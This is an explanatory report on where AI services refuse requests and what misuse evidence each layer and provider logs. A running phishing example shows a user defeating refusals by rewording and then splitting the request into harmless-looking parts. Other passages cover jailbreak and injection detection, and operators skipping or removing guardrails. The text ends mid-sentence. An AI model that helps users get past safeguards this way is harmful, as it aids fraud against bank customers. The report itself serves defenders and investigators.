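# How the layer where an AI service refuses a request determines what misuse evidence is recorded

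## The four places a request can be refused, and what a useful record contains

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, set rules for their use, and their services refuse requests that appear to break those rules. A refusal here means any decision not to serve all or part of a request. Each refusal can leave a record of who made the request, what they asked for, which check stopped it and what the service returned. Investigators use these records to find people trying to misuse a service, sometimes before any of them succeeds. How much a record contains, and which company holds it, depends heavily on where in the system the refusal happened.

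Up to three companies handle a request. The application operator, such as a shop with a help chatbot or a firm that sells a writing assistant, builds a product on a model and sends its users' requests to that model. The developer trained the model. The operator can buy access directly from the developer or through a host, a cloud company that runs the model for the operator, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models and Amazon Web Services (AWS) does with Anthropic's.

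Suppose someone with an account on an AI writing assistant asks it for a phishing message, one that poses as a bank to collect customers' passwords. The service refuses. The user rewrites the request four times, each with a new pretext, and is refused each time. The user then splits the job into three requests that look innocent on their own: a polite customer notice, a plain sign-in form, and a more urgent version of a paragraph. A filter that checks these three requests separately has little reason to block them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. A user asks a company's AI travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email, supposedly to test security, and after several refusals gradually steers it toward malicious content.

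### From the application to the answer

The request for the bank message first goes through the operator's gateway filter, if the operator has one. The operator configures this filter, which checks requests before they reach the host or developer. Google Cloud sells one called Model Armor. If the filter stops the request, no other company receives it, so only the operator could have a log of it, and even that log may not exist. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes a setting that the operator switches on to make Model Armor log the prompt, the response and the filter's evaluation.

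The input classifier comes after the gateway. It is an automated check, run by the developer or host, that scores a request before the model produces any answer. Providers report refusals at this point differently. Microsoft returns an HTTP 400 error when a prompt reaches a filtered category and severity. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the operator instead gets a successful response (HTTP 200) with empty content, the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". An operator who monitors only error rates will miss all of Anthropic's refusals, as its *Handle streaming refusals* points out.

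The same error code can also mean different things on different services. A 400 from Anthropic means that the input failed a validation check. On Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, a 400 can mean that the system detected apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

The model itself may also refuse, in a reply written as ordinary text. No field tells the operator's software that the reply is a refusal, so a person or another program has to read it to find out. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a test of 480 prompts on risky biology, counted the 93 provider-side blocks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol separately from the model's own refusals. When a reply refused and then gave technical details, *BioDisclose* graded it on the details it disclosed.

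The output filter comes last. It is an automated check that runs during or after generation and can stop or withhold the answer. If the service waits for the whole answer before delivering it, the user normally sees none of a blocked answer. When Microsoft streams an answer, it passes each finished segment to the user until the filter detects something, so the first half of the bank message could already be on the screen. Anthropic tells operators to discard partial output after a mid-stream refusal, which keeps it out of the rest of the conversation, but the user may already have read it.

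Anthropic uses the same stop reason whether its classifiers act before any output or partway through, and no field in the refusal identifies the layer. An operator can infer the layer from the count of output tokens (the word fragments that models generate), since zero means the refusal came before any answer. It's worth storing that inference at the time, because the layer determines what a later reader can expect to find.

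Agents, which are models that act through tools such as search or email, add more places to check. Microsoft lists four: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The model generates the proposed tool call, so a check on it belongs with the output filters. A check on the tool's response examines incoming text, much as an input classifier does.

### Who ends up with the log

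The operator knows its users and can log everything that passes through its own product. How much the developer can see depends on whether another company hosts the model. Microsoft states that prompts and answers on the models it hosts are not available to OpenAI or the other developers. So if the bank requests go through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI's investigators can't read them there.

How much Bedrock traffic AWS stores depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the traffic that a classifier flagged, but for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it stores all traffic. In both cases, AWS keeps the traffic for a limited time, makes exceptions for some customers, and does not share the text with the model's developer. This arrangement is recent, and the holder of the log for the same model can change within months. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers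 to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic before they could call the model.

Developers and hosts see the operator's account, but they can tell which user made a request only if the operator passes on some identifier. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that operators attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, and it can be a hash (a scrambled form) of an email address or internal ID. The identifier does not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions, so the operator has to send the same value each time. Without it, the requests for the bank message appear under the same account as everything else the writing assistant sends. OpenAI presents the identifier partly as protection for the operator, because it makes one user's misuse less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation.

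### Blocking, flagging and later review

A block is a refusal by a filter or classifier. A flag marks a request or an answer as suspicious, whether or not the system also blocks it. Operators can often choose between them. Microsoft offers "Annotate" and "Annotate and block" for models, but only the second for agents. Google Cloud's Model Armor inspects and blocks by default, but it also has an inspect-only mode that evaluates requests without acting on them.

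For several of its checks, Microsoft's output has separate "detected" and "filtered" fields. In the sample response in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the answer matches code from a public repository, so "detected" is true, but "filtered" is false and the user still receives the answer. A log with a single column for blocked requests would not record that match.

Some interventions fit neither label well. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering". When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the model's system prompt that change how it answers. The user still gets a reply, perhaps a harmless one, that need not reveal that a classifier fired.

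Flags are often wrong. Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic identified them as harmless only after a second system reviewed several flagged conversations together. A harmless request that a filter or classifier flags or blocks is a false positive, and a record should allow such errors to be corrected.

The second system worked after the fact rather than refusing requests. Checks that run before or during an answer have to be quick, and Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens while keeping computing costs down. Later review can spend more time on less material. In a May 2025 document, Anthropic described pairing its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks (prompts built to get past safeguards). It also uses hierarchical summarization, which summarizes each interaction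 and then analyses the summaries together to find problems visible only at the account level.

Microsoft keeps the same separation. Its content filters run while the service processes a request, and a separate abuse-monitoring system looks for recurring behaviour, samples prompts and answers, and sends them to AI review and, where necessary, to human reviewers. OpenAI likewise lists "offline detection and threat disruption" beside model refusals and system-level classifiers in its defences against cyber abuse. Some checks fall between the two. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer to a user it suspects while it runs further checks, and it shows none of the text if the answer fails them.

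Later review also has different consequences from a block, which ends one request. A reviewer can warn a user or close an account, and OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Review is probably how the bank message case gets solved, since the last three requests look suspicious only next to the first five. But reviewers can read only what someone stored, and the claim that early blocking hides misuse rests on this limit.

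### The fields of a misuse record

A record is everything stored about one request. A full one would have these fields:

| Field | What it should hold |
|---|---|
| Account | The customer account that sent the request, and the user's account with the operator |
| End user | A stable identifier for the person, hashed if necessary |
| Time and request ID | When each layer handled the request, and an ID that other logs share |
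| Request text | The wording as it reached the layer that refused it |
| Earlier turns | The conversation up to that point, with the operator's standing instructions |
| Verdict | Category, score or severity, and separate entries for flagged and blocked |
| Layer | Gateway filter, input classifier, model or output filter |
| Model version | The model that answered or declined, and any other model that tried |
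| Answer | The full or partial text, and how much of it reached the user |
| Tool calls | The actions the model proposed, which of them ran, and what came back |
| Next action | Whether the user rewrote the request, split it, or gave up |

No provider returns all of this. A refusal response from Anthropic includes an ID, the model, a category, an explanation and token counts, but no score. The category can be permanently empty when a refusal fits none of the named policy areas, and the wording of the explanation can change, so counts based on it are unreliable. Microsoft grades severity for its main harm categories on a four-level scale from safe to high. The operator already has the request text and earlier turns because it sent them, and is responsible for saving them with the verdict.

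The model version takes more care because of fallback, which sends a refused request to another model that may answer it. When an operator turns this on at Anthropic and the second model answers, the response ends like any other, and the refusal is recorded only in a marker inside the response and in a list of attempts. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of that conversation can go straight to the second model, and they carry no marker because no model declined them. If the bank user stays in one conversation, the count of refusals could drop to zero while the user carries on as before.

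"Next action" is the only field that nobody can fill in when the refusal happens. Someone has to add it later by matching records from the same person. It may well be the most informative field in the bank case. A single request for a fake bank message could come from a trainer preparing a fraud-awareness exercise, but that explanation is less plausible when the person rewrites the request four times and then splits it into harmless-looking pieces.

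A complete record is also a hazard. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a travel booking succeeds, but the logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text, where internal staff can read them.

### Three uses for the same record

Automated detection needs many records with consistent labels, but it doesn't always need the text of the requests. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, it gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. A rule like that requires only an account, a risk level and a time. Catching the bank user's rewrites requires more information. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how similar refused prompts are to each other and watching for sudden shifts in the intent labels within a session. The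 similarity measure needs the refused wording, or at least a numerical representation of it.

Threat intelligence is the study of who is misusing a service, how, and why. It deals with far fewer cases and needs much more detail about each: the full text in order, the pretexts the user tried, the bank they chose, and whether a second account sent the same wording the next day. Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as unusual spikes in an account's activity, with typical usage, and checks its internal data against outside sources such as industry reporting. An analyst who knows only that an account had five refusals for fraud knows where to look but very little else.

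Incident review starts from a harm or a near miss and works backwards. Zhang and colleagues call for trace-back reports that reconstruct the order and causes of an incident across the whole application. For the bank message, the reviewer would have to establish whether an output filter let part of a draft through, and which model served the three innocent-looking parts and when.

The reviewer also has to establish who knew, and notices from the provider help if the operator keeps them. A safety case from OpenAI has a creation time, an identifier for the user or organisation, a warning or deactivation notice, and a reason, which may be blank. AWS sends its questions about suspected violations to the email address on the customer's account, so the reviewer may have to find out whether anyone was reading that mailbox.

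## Recording what a gateway filter blocks

A gateway filter must quickly decide whether to pass a request to the model, and operators can use several kinds of check. The simplest is a list of forbidden words. A list that includes "phishing" would stop the first request for the bank message, but it would also stop a trainer who asks how to recognise phishing and miss a rewrite that asks for "an urgent notice from the bank". Pattern matching suits text with a regular shape, such as card numbers. To catch a harmful meaning in any wording, operators need a classifier trained to sort text into categories, usually a smaller model than the one it protects.

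Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to many websites, uses a classifier to detect unsafe topics. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that keyword lists were too easy to get around. The company chose Llama Guard 3, an open model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and gives a category such as hate or criminal planning. Another check looks for personal data. The checks run in parallel, each with a two-second limit, and if one times out, Cloudflare proceeds with the results it has. An empty topic field in the log may therefore only mean that the check didn't finish.

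A developer's account-level detection can't count requests that the gateway filter blocks before they reach the developer. If the filter blocks all five phishing requests and passes the three harmless-looking ones, OpenAI's count of high-risk requests for that user would stay at zero, and Anthropic's account-level summaries would cover only the three that passed.

Even the operator's own application may have no record of the five blocked requests. Cloudflare's filter runs in front of both the application and the model, so a blocked request never reaches the application's conversation history. The operator can check this for any single request in the web traffic log, where Cloudflare leaves the `EdgeServerIP` field empty if it made no request to the operator's server.

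### Cloudflare's Firewall for AI

Cloudflare now calls this product AI Security for Apps. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, it first finds the addresses on a site that lead to a language model, partly by their response times, since most take more than a second. It labels those addresses and checks all traffic to them, even if the operator has written no rules. Then it applies any rules the operator has written, such as blocking every prompt with an injection score below 30. This score estimates how likely a prompt is to be an attempt to override the model's instructions, on a scale from 1 to 99 where low numbers mean high risk.

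In production mode, the standard setup, the log records the results of the checks but not the prompt. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists these results: the kinds of personal data found, the unsafe topics, the injection score, an estimated token count, and scores for any topics the operator has defined. In May, Cloudflare added four of these to the logs that customers export (Cloudflare, 2026). The four did not include the scores for operator-defined topics, so an operator who defines "fake bank notices" as a topic should check whether its scores are exported.

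To keep the text, the operator turns on a ready-made set of rules called the AI Security Log Mode Ruleset, sets its action to "Log", and supplies an encryption key. Cloudflare then stores the whole request body, which only someone with the matching private key can read. Neither mode stores the model's answer. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, the checks and the text logging are paid additions to the Enterprise plan.

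The two modes can run together. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* explains that the operator's own rules run before the ruleset that stores the text, so a request blocked by one of those rules never reaches that ruleset. An operator with both modes on would have the text of suspicious requests it let through, but not of the ones its own rules blocked. Cloudflare suggests setting the operator's own rules to "Log" during a trial, but then the bank requests go through to the model. The ready-made ruleset can also block requests, but it has no score thresholds, and Cloudflare warns of more false positives.

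None of the AI fields identifies the user. An operator can match an event to its own sign-in records by time and network address, but this is unreliable when many people share an address. Having the application put a session ID in the request body works better, because log mode then stores the ID with the prompt.

### Model Armor

An operator's application can send a prompt directly to Google Cloud's Model Armor, which checks it against the filters and thresholds in the operator's template. Model Armor returns an overall result, `MATCH_FOUND` or `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, and a result for each filter, in the format described in Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*. The application can then refuse the request or call the model. If it calls the model, it can send the answer to Model Armor to be checked too.

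The template also contains the logging setting, called `log_sanitize_operations` in Google Cloud. When the application refuses a prompt at this point, the log entry contains the prompt and the verdict but no model response. The setting can't log verdicts without prompts, so an operator who is nervous about storing prompts may leave it off and lose the verdicts too.

Floor settings are minimum filters for a whole project. They cover Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform and tool servers that Google manages. Each of the two has its own logging switch, which operators who use floor settings have to check in addition to the template. Another template setting, `log_template_operations`, records changes to the template itself, so an incident reviewer could see that someone loosened a threshold the day before the incident.

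A direct call authenticates the operator's software but doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt. To help trace requests, the operator can generate a random correlation ID for each one and send it in the `MA-Client-Correlation-Id` header. An analyst can then search the log for that ID, but can link it to a person only if the operator also saved it with the user's account in its own database. If the application sends the same ID when it checks the answer, the analyst can find both log entries with one search.

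Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies, calls Model Armor itself, so here the identity is in Google's logs and the operator has to join them. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* describes how. Each interaction leaves a Model Armor entry with the detailed verdict and no user, and a `consumed_api` entry with the user and a session token. It also leaves an audit entry with a short verdict and a trace ID, an identifier that links log entries from the same operation. To find who sent a blocked prompt, the analyst does the following:

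1. Take the label `client_correlation_id` from the Model Armor entry. It has the form `AS|ASSISTANT_RESOURCE|SESSION_TOKEN`.
2. Split it at the vertical bars and keep the last part, the session token.
3. In this token and in the `assistToken` field of each `consumed_api` entry, replace hyphens with plus signs and underscores with slashes, and remove any equals signs at the end.
4. Where the two tokens match, read the user's identity from the field `userIamPrincipal`.

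The character replacement is necessary because the same token can appear in the logs in two forms, such as `k7-Qz_4` and `k7+Qz/4=` (an invented example). An analyst who searched for one form when the logs contained the other would find nothing and might conclude that the user was unknown.

Google supplies a script for this join, but it searches only the past hour and fetches at most 100 Model Armor entries and 500 from Gemini Enterprise. A busy company would have to raise those limits or miss matches. The join is simpler when an agent calls an outside tool, because Model Armor's own entry then includes the trace ID if the operator has turned on tracing.

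### Bedrock Guardrails

Guardrails is a filter that the operator configures and AWS runs inside its Bedrock service. When it blocks a prompt, AWS returns a message that the operator wrote in advance and doesn't send the prompt to the model. The request still reaches AWS, which has its own abuse monitoring. The model's developer often loses little evidence, because for many models AWS doesn't share the text of requests with the developer anyway.

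By default, the operator gets a count of the filter's interventions and a list of model calls. The count is a metric called `InvocationsIntervened`, which the operator can break down by type of policy, as AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* describes. The list comes from CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions in a customer's account. Each entry for a model call shows the caller, time, network address and model, but not the prompt or the filter's verdict, so these records don't show which calls triggered the filter.

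Operators can add the verdict by turning on "data events" for guardrails, at extra cost. The sample event in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the category, the filter's confidence and the action taken, but again not the text. If an organization applies its own guardrail on top of the application's, the event lists both results in no fixed order and doesn't show which guardrail produced each one. Correcting a false positive would require the guardrail's trace, a detailed report the application can request with each call.

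The text comes from a separate feature called invocation logging, which is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Operators can send its entries to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, or to S3, its file storage. Each entry includes the request ID, time, model, request body and response body. There is no separate field for the guardrail's verdict, so an analyst has to look for the verdict in the response body. Bodies over 100 KB go to S3 as separate files, so an operator who uses only CloudWatch may not have the longest conversations.

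Invocation logging also misses some traffic because it covers only four operations on the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. It doesn't record calls through the newer `bedrock-mantle` endpoint or calls to `ApplyGuardrail`, an AWS operation that runs a guardrail without calling a model. An operator that uses `ApplyGuardrail` to screen text for a model hosted elsewhere has to keep its own record of that text.

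AWS fills in the caller's identity automatically, but the caller is usually the operator's server, so all users of the writing assistant could appear under one role name. The operator controls only the `requestMetadata` field, a set of optional tags. A hashed user ID there would distinguish the bank user from everyone else.

### Unmasked text in Bedrock's logs

Guardrails can block personal data or mask it, for example by replacing a card number with a tag. Garcia (2025), who writes for the cloud security company Prowler, reported in *Securing Your Amazon Bedrock Environments With Prowler* that the logs kept the original data, and published excerpts showing a full card number in plain text both after a block and after masking.

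AWS's documentation now confirms most of this. The page *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* states that the `input` field in CloudWatch logs always holds the original request, whatever the guardrail did. It adds that the trace's `match` field deliberately holds the original value so that the application can use it. The page doesn't mention `modelOutput`, a part of the trace that in Garcia's excerpt contains the model's unmasked answer, including the card number. Its statement about `input` covers only CloudWatch, but S3 entries have the same format, so they probably hold the original request too.

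Garcia treats this as a security problem, which it is for card numbers, but it also helps misuse investigations because the wording of the bank message remains on record after the block.

### What the bank message leaves behind

Suppose each product blocks the first bank request because of its topic. The operator would then have the following:

| Product | Text logging off | Text logging on | Link to the user |
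|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Time, rule, topic category, injection score, token count | The same, plus the encrypted request body, but only if no earlier rule blocked the request | Time and network address, or a session ID in the body |
| Model Armor, called directly | No entry for the check | Prompt, verdict, correlation ID | The operator's own table of correlation IDs |
| Bedrock Guardrails | A higher count and a record of the call; the category too, if data events are on | Original prompt and the operator's prepared refusal message | A tag that the operator adds to each call |

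### Finding the gaps

Cloudflare's production mode records the filter's verdict without the text, as do Bedrock's data events when invocation logging is off. The bank user's five attempts would appear as five events in the same category, minutes apart, with slightly different token counts if Cloudflare recorded them. An analyst could guess that one person was rewriting one request, but couldn't check that guess or read the pretexts. Turning on text logging afterwards doesn't recover the wording, so the operator has to decide before the first incident whether to log text.

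When a log records the text of a request but not who sent it, the gap is harder to notice because the entries look complete. On Bedrock, one sign is a single caller with far more conversations than one person could hold. With Model Armor, one sign is a correlation ID that appears in no other log. An analyst can check by picking a few blocked requests at random and trying to name the account behind each. If the analyst can't, there is also no way to tell whether five refusals came from one person or five.

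Some requests skip the filter. Cloudflare checks only requests in JSON, a common data format, so it doesn't check prompts that a chat feature sends in another format. These requests should appear as traffic to a labelled address where Cloudflare detected no prompt. On Bedrock, software that names the guardrail in each call can also leave it out. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a training post on a personal blog, describes two remedies: a policy that applies the guardrail to every call, and an access rule that rejects calls without it. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, can detect someone removing a guardrail after signing in from a new location.

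An operator can look for skipped checks on Bedrock by comparing the number of model calls in CloudTrail with the number of guardrail checks on input. Streamed answers inflate the first number because CloudTrail writes one event when a streamed call begins and another, under the same name, when it ends. If the log includes data events, it also contains a copy of each event, so one streamed call is counted as four and most calls seem to have skipped the filter. Counting only management events of the type `AwsApiCall` avoids this.

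Some of the secrets in the logs come from prompts the filter blocked. If text logging is on, a filter that blocks prompts containing card numbers leaves a collection of those prompts in the logs. Garcia recommends encrypting the logs, limiting who can open them, and scanning them with Macie, an AWS tool that searches S3 for personal data. For CloudWatch, AWS's *Help protect sensitive log data with masking* describes policies that hide chosen types of data when someone reads or exports the log. Hiding card numbers would barely affect an investigation of the bank message. Hiding web and email addresses needs more thought, because one of them could be the address of the fake sign-in page.

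## Recording what an input classifier blocks

A request that passes the gateway reaches the developer or host with its full text and the operator's account attached. If an input classifier blocks it there, the operator and the company running the classifier can each record it. Neither has an answer to store unless a second model responds to the request, so nobody can tell whether the first model would have refused anyway or how much its answer would have helped the user.

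The company that runs the classifier can store the blocked request's wording, the earlier turns, the account, the time, the category and a score. Anthropic keeps classification scores for flagged chats in its consumer products longer than it keeps the chats themselves. Operators who build on Anthropic's models get a category at most.

### Anthropic's refusal response

Suppose the writing assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1 without fallback, and a classifier blocks the first bank request. The operator's software receives these fields:

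| Field | Value | Use in a misuse record |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A code for this response | Links the refusal to the operator's own log |
| `model` | `claude-fable-5-1` | Shows which model the request was for |
| `content` | An empty list | Confirms that the user saw no text |
| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | The field to count |
| `stop_details.category` | One of five policy areas, or null | Sorts refusals by subject |
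| `stop_details.explanation` | A sentence for people to read, or null | Can go on the user's screen |
| `usage.input_tokens` | The length of the prompt | Gives a rough idea of the request if nobody kept the text |
| `usage.output_tokens` | 0 | Places the refusal before any output |

For every other stop reason, `stop_details` is null. If a classifier finds a request slightly suspicious but lets it through, the operator won't learn that from the response.

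Some refusals are easy to miss. In a Message Batch, which processes many requests together, a refused request has the result type `succeeded`. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the same stop reason as a finished answer, `end_turn`, and null `stop_details`. Anthropic tells operators to look for "refusal" in both places.

The stop reason doesn't prove that a classifier refused the request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) states that the model's own refusals can have the same stop reason, while Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* attributes it to safety classifiers. A named category suggests that a classifier was responsible. If the category is null, it's safer to record the layer as uncertain.

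### Categories and billing

Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any output and not for others, depending on the category:

| Category | What the request could involve | Billed before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Developing AI models that compete with Anthropic's | Yes |
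| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |
| null | No named category | No |

On 2 June, Anthropic stopped charging for requests refused before any output, and on 24 September it resumed charging for the three billed categories (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Anthropic wants the charge to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who tries thousands of rewrites on the biology classifier now pays for each one it blocks.

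Anthropic chose the categories where it measures low volumes of false positives, so a `bio` refusal is probably better evidence of misuse than a `cyber` one. But a category with little traffic could produce few false positives and still often be wrong. Billing reports can't replace a log of refusals, because a `cyber` refusal before any output isn't billed, although it still counts against the operator's rate limit.

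The bank message's category is hard to predict. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block phishing that delivers malware, but leaves out fraud and social engineering with no malware or other cyber context. A version of the message without malware might be blocked as `general_harms`, or it might pass the classifiers and be refused by the model. A version with an infected attachment should count as `cyber`. An analyst who searched for only one category could miss part of what the user did.

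A `reasoning_extraction` refusal usually comes from a prompt that asks the model to include its reasoning in the answer. That wording can be in the operator's standing instructions or tool descriptions, so the refusal may have nothing to do with the user. If the operator of the writing assistant adds a "reasoning" field to its output format, requests from all its customers could start triggering refusals at the same time.

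The categories are also recent and have changed, which affects any comparison over time. When Anthropic first documented the field on 28 May 2026, it named two categories, `cyber` and `bio`. It added `reasoning_extraction` on 9 June, when it launched Fable 5. At first, Fable 5 could switch people who were building their own AI to a less capable model without any visible sign. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make those safeguards visible.

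### Linking a block to a person

Operators can choose whether to send Anthropic a hashed ID for each user, as with OpenAI's safety identifier. Anthropic also advises them to store an ID with every call so that they can later find specific content in their own systems.

In October, Anthropic added a more formal arrangement for platforms, gateways and resellers. *User Profiles* describes how an operator registers an end customer, gets an ID and sends it with each request for that customer. Anthropic can then restrict or ban one customer instead of the operator's whole organisation. The operator can check the profile's `enforcement_status` field, or ask for access to automatic notices when a restriction begins or ends. An incident reviewer should keep a record of the status and any notices, because a refusal response doesn't show whether Anthropic acted against the customer.

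Fable models normally come with mandatory 30-day data retention, which many regulated companies found difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an option for these companies to store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them.

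Customers who choose this arrangement should get warnings about patterns across sessions and accounts, which no single refusal response contains. But Anthropic's investigators may find it harder to compare the wording of different customers' blocked requests.

### When a second model answers

With fallback on, the record of a blocked request gains a reply. Anthropic's server-side version works like this:

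1. The operator sends a request to Fable 5.1 with the `fallbacks` setting, which is either `default` or a list of up to three models.
2. A classifier blocks the request.
3. Anthropic's service sends the same request to the next model on the list. In `default` mode, it uses the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal.
4. The operator gets one response, with the second model's name in the `model` field and usually an ordinary stop reason such as `end_turn`.

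A `fallback` block in the content records the refusal, with the names of both models and the category. The attempts are listed in `usage.iterations`. Fable 5.1's entry is a `message` with zero output tokens, unless it had already written something, in which case the entry shows those tokens. The second model's entry is a `fallback_message`. The sample block in Bricken and colleagues' guide from June has no category, so analysts may be unable to sort older records by subject.

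The second model's reply can help a reviewer judge whether the block was correct. If the model gives a student an ordinary explanation of how vaccines work, the block was probably a false positive. If it writes a refusal instead, that is some evidence that the block was correct. Logs will still record the written refusal as an answer, because only a classifier's block sends a request to another model.

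The second model's reply is weaker evidence of what the first model would have given the user. For biology, Anthropic routes Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much. A vague or mistaken answer from Opus 5 doesn't mean that Fable 5 would have given one.

Some refusals still reach the operator. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for `reasoning_extraction`, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the operator gets the refusal with a suggested model to try. If the requested model and all three on the operator's list decline, the operator receives only the last model's refusal, and the other three appear only in `usage.iterations`.

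Operators can also retry in their own software, which they must do for Claude Haiku 5.5. The retry is then a separate request with its own ID, so the operator should save a link between the two requests.

### How fallback lowers the count

For about an hour after a fallback, later turns of the conversation can skip Fable 5.1 and so produce no new refusal. This applies only to requests that include the `fallbacks` setting. Skipping the model avoids paying for attempts that a classifier would probably block again. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a stored hash of its text.

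Suppose the bank user's first request asks for an infected attachment and a classifier blocks it as `cyber`. The user stays in the same conversation for all eight requests and finishes within the hour. The second model replies every time, sometimes with a refusal in its own words. The operator would get these counts:

| What the operator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses with the stop reason `refusal` | 0 |
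| New `fallback` blocks | 1 |
| Responses with a `fallback_message` entry | 8 |

None of these counts is the number of requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers would have blocked, which might be five. The third count is the most useful because an analyst can use it to find the whole conversation, including the three harmless-looking requests at the end. For the same reason, Bricken and colleagues recommend using `usage.iterations` to identify which model answered.

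A text search of the logs could give another count. The operator has to send the `fallback` block back as part of the conversation on every later turn, so the search would find the same block in the logged requests seven more times.

The count also depends on whether the user starts new conversations. The routing follows the text of the conversation, so a new conversation should start with Fable 5.1 again. If the bank user opened a new chat for each of the five rewrites, the operator could see five `fallback` blocks instead of one. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so a request may also go to Fable 5.1 again in the middle of a conversation.

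Software can raise the refusal count. Without fallback, resending a request to the same model usually leads to another refusal because the blocked text is still in the conversation. An agent that hands parts of a job to other agents can cause several refusals in one turn. An analyst can separate these refusals from a person's attempts by comparing the wording, since an automatic retry repeats the same text while the bank user changes it each time.

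Anthropic advises operators to log one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two totals. A gap can show that some part of the application is sending requests without a fallback model. For a misuse investigation, it's better to group both kinds of event by user and conversation, and to store the requested model, the answering model and the category with each event.

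### Blocked and detected attempts on Azure

Microsoft's Azure cloud gives operators more information about suspicious requests that it doesn't block. One of its input checks, Prompt Shields, looks for two kinds of attack. In a user prompt attack, the user tries to override the model's rules, for example by inventing a persona without rules. In a document attack, someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads. A record should state which kind was detected, because the user in a document attack may be the victim.

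When Azure blocks a prompt, the operator gets only a 400 error. If the operator has set the shield to annotate, the model answers as usual and the response includes a `prompt_filter_results` section. Microsoft's sample shows a jailbreak that was detected but not filtered, without a score or the name of the technique.

Microsoft suggests switching from "block" to "annotate" when false positives are a problem. The operator can then store the model's answer with each suspicious prompt, but real attacks also reach the model.

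Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security monitoring product, can turn these results into alerts for the operator's security team. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists one for a jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields blocked and another for an attempt that they only detected:

| Target | Blocked | Only detected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `AI.Azure_Jailbreak.ContentFiltering.BlockedAttempt` | `AI.Azure_Jailbreak.ContentFiltering.DetectedAttempt` |
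| Agent (preview) | `Azure_Agentic_BlockedJailbreak` | `AI.Azure_Agentic_Jailbreak` |

All four alerts have medium severity. A reviewer should probably open the "detected" alerts first, since those prompts got past the shield and the user may have received an answer. The shield let such a prompt through either because of the operator's settings, which the operator can change, or because confidence in the detection was low, in which case someone has to read the prompt.

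The alert for a blocked attempt on an agent is the only one of the four whose name doesn't start with `AI.`. A search for that prefix would return the attempts that got through but miss the ones that Prompt Shields stopped.

The bank user might not trigger any of these alerts. Asking for a phishing message under the pretext of staff training isn't an attempt to change the model's rules, and Microsoft lists no alert for a prompt that the ordinary harm filters block. Defender has a high-severity alert for phishing addresses in a user's prompt, so pasting in the address of the fake sign-in page might trigger it. It also has a low-severity preview alert for reconnaissance, such as attempts to extract the system's instructions, which may come before a jailbreak.

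### Blocks on harmless requests

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely to be harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. When the company restored access to Fable 5 in July, it added a classifier that stops one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

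The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries when Fable 5 launched. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. An operator's count of `bio` refusals could therefore have dropped sharply that month even if its users kept asking the same questions. The refusal response includes the model's name but not the classifier's version, so an analyst has to infer the version by comparing the date of each refusal with Anthropic's announcements.

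The most extreme example comes from a puzzle benchmark. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, hid logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. In one, the model has to work out from shipping papers which crate belongs to whom. Eisner gave the same 600 puzzles to 25 models, and provider-side filters blocked many of them on some of Anthropic's models:

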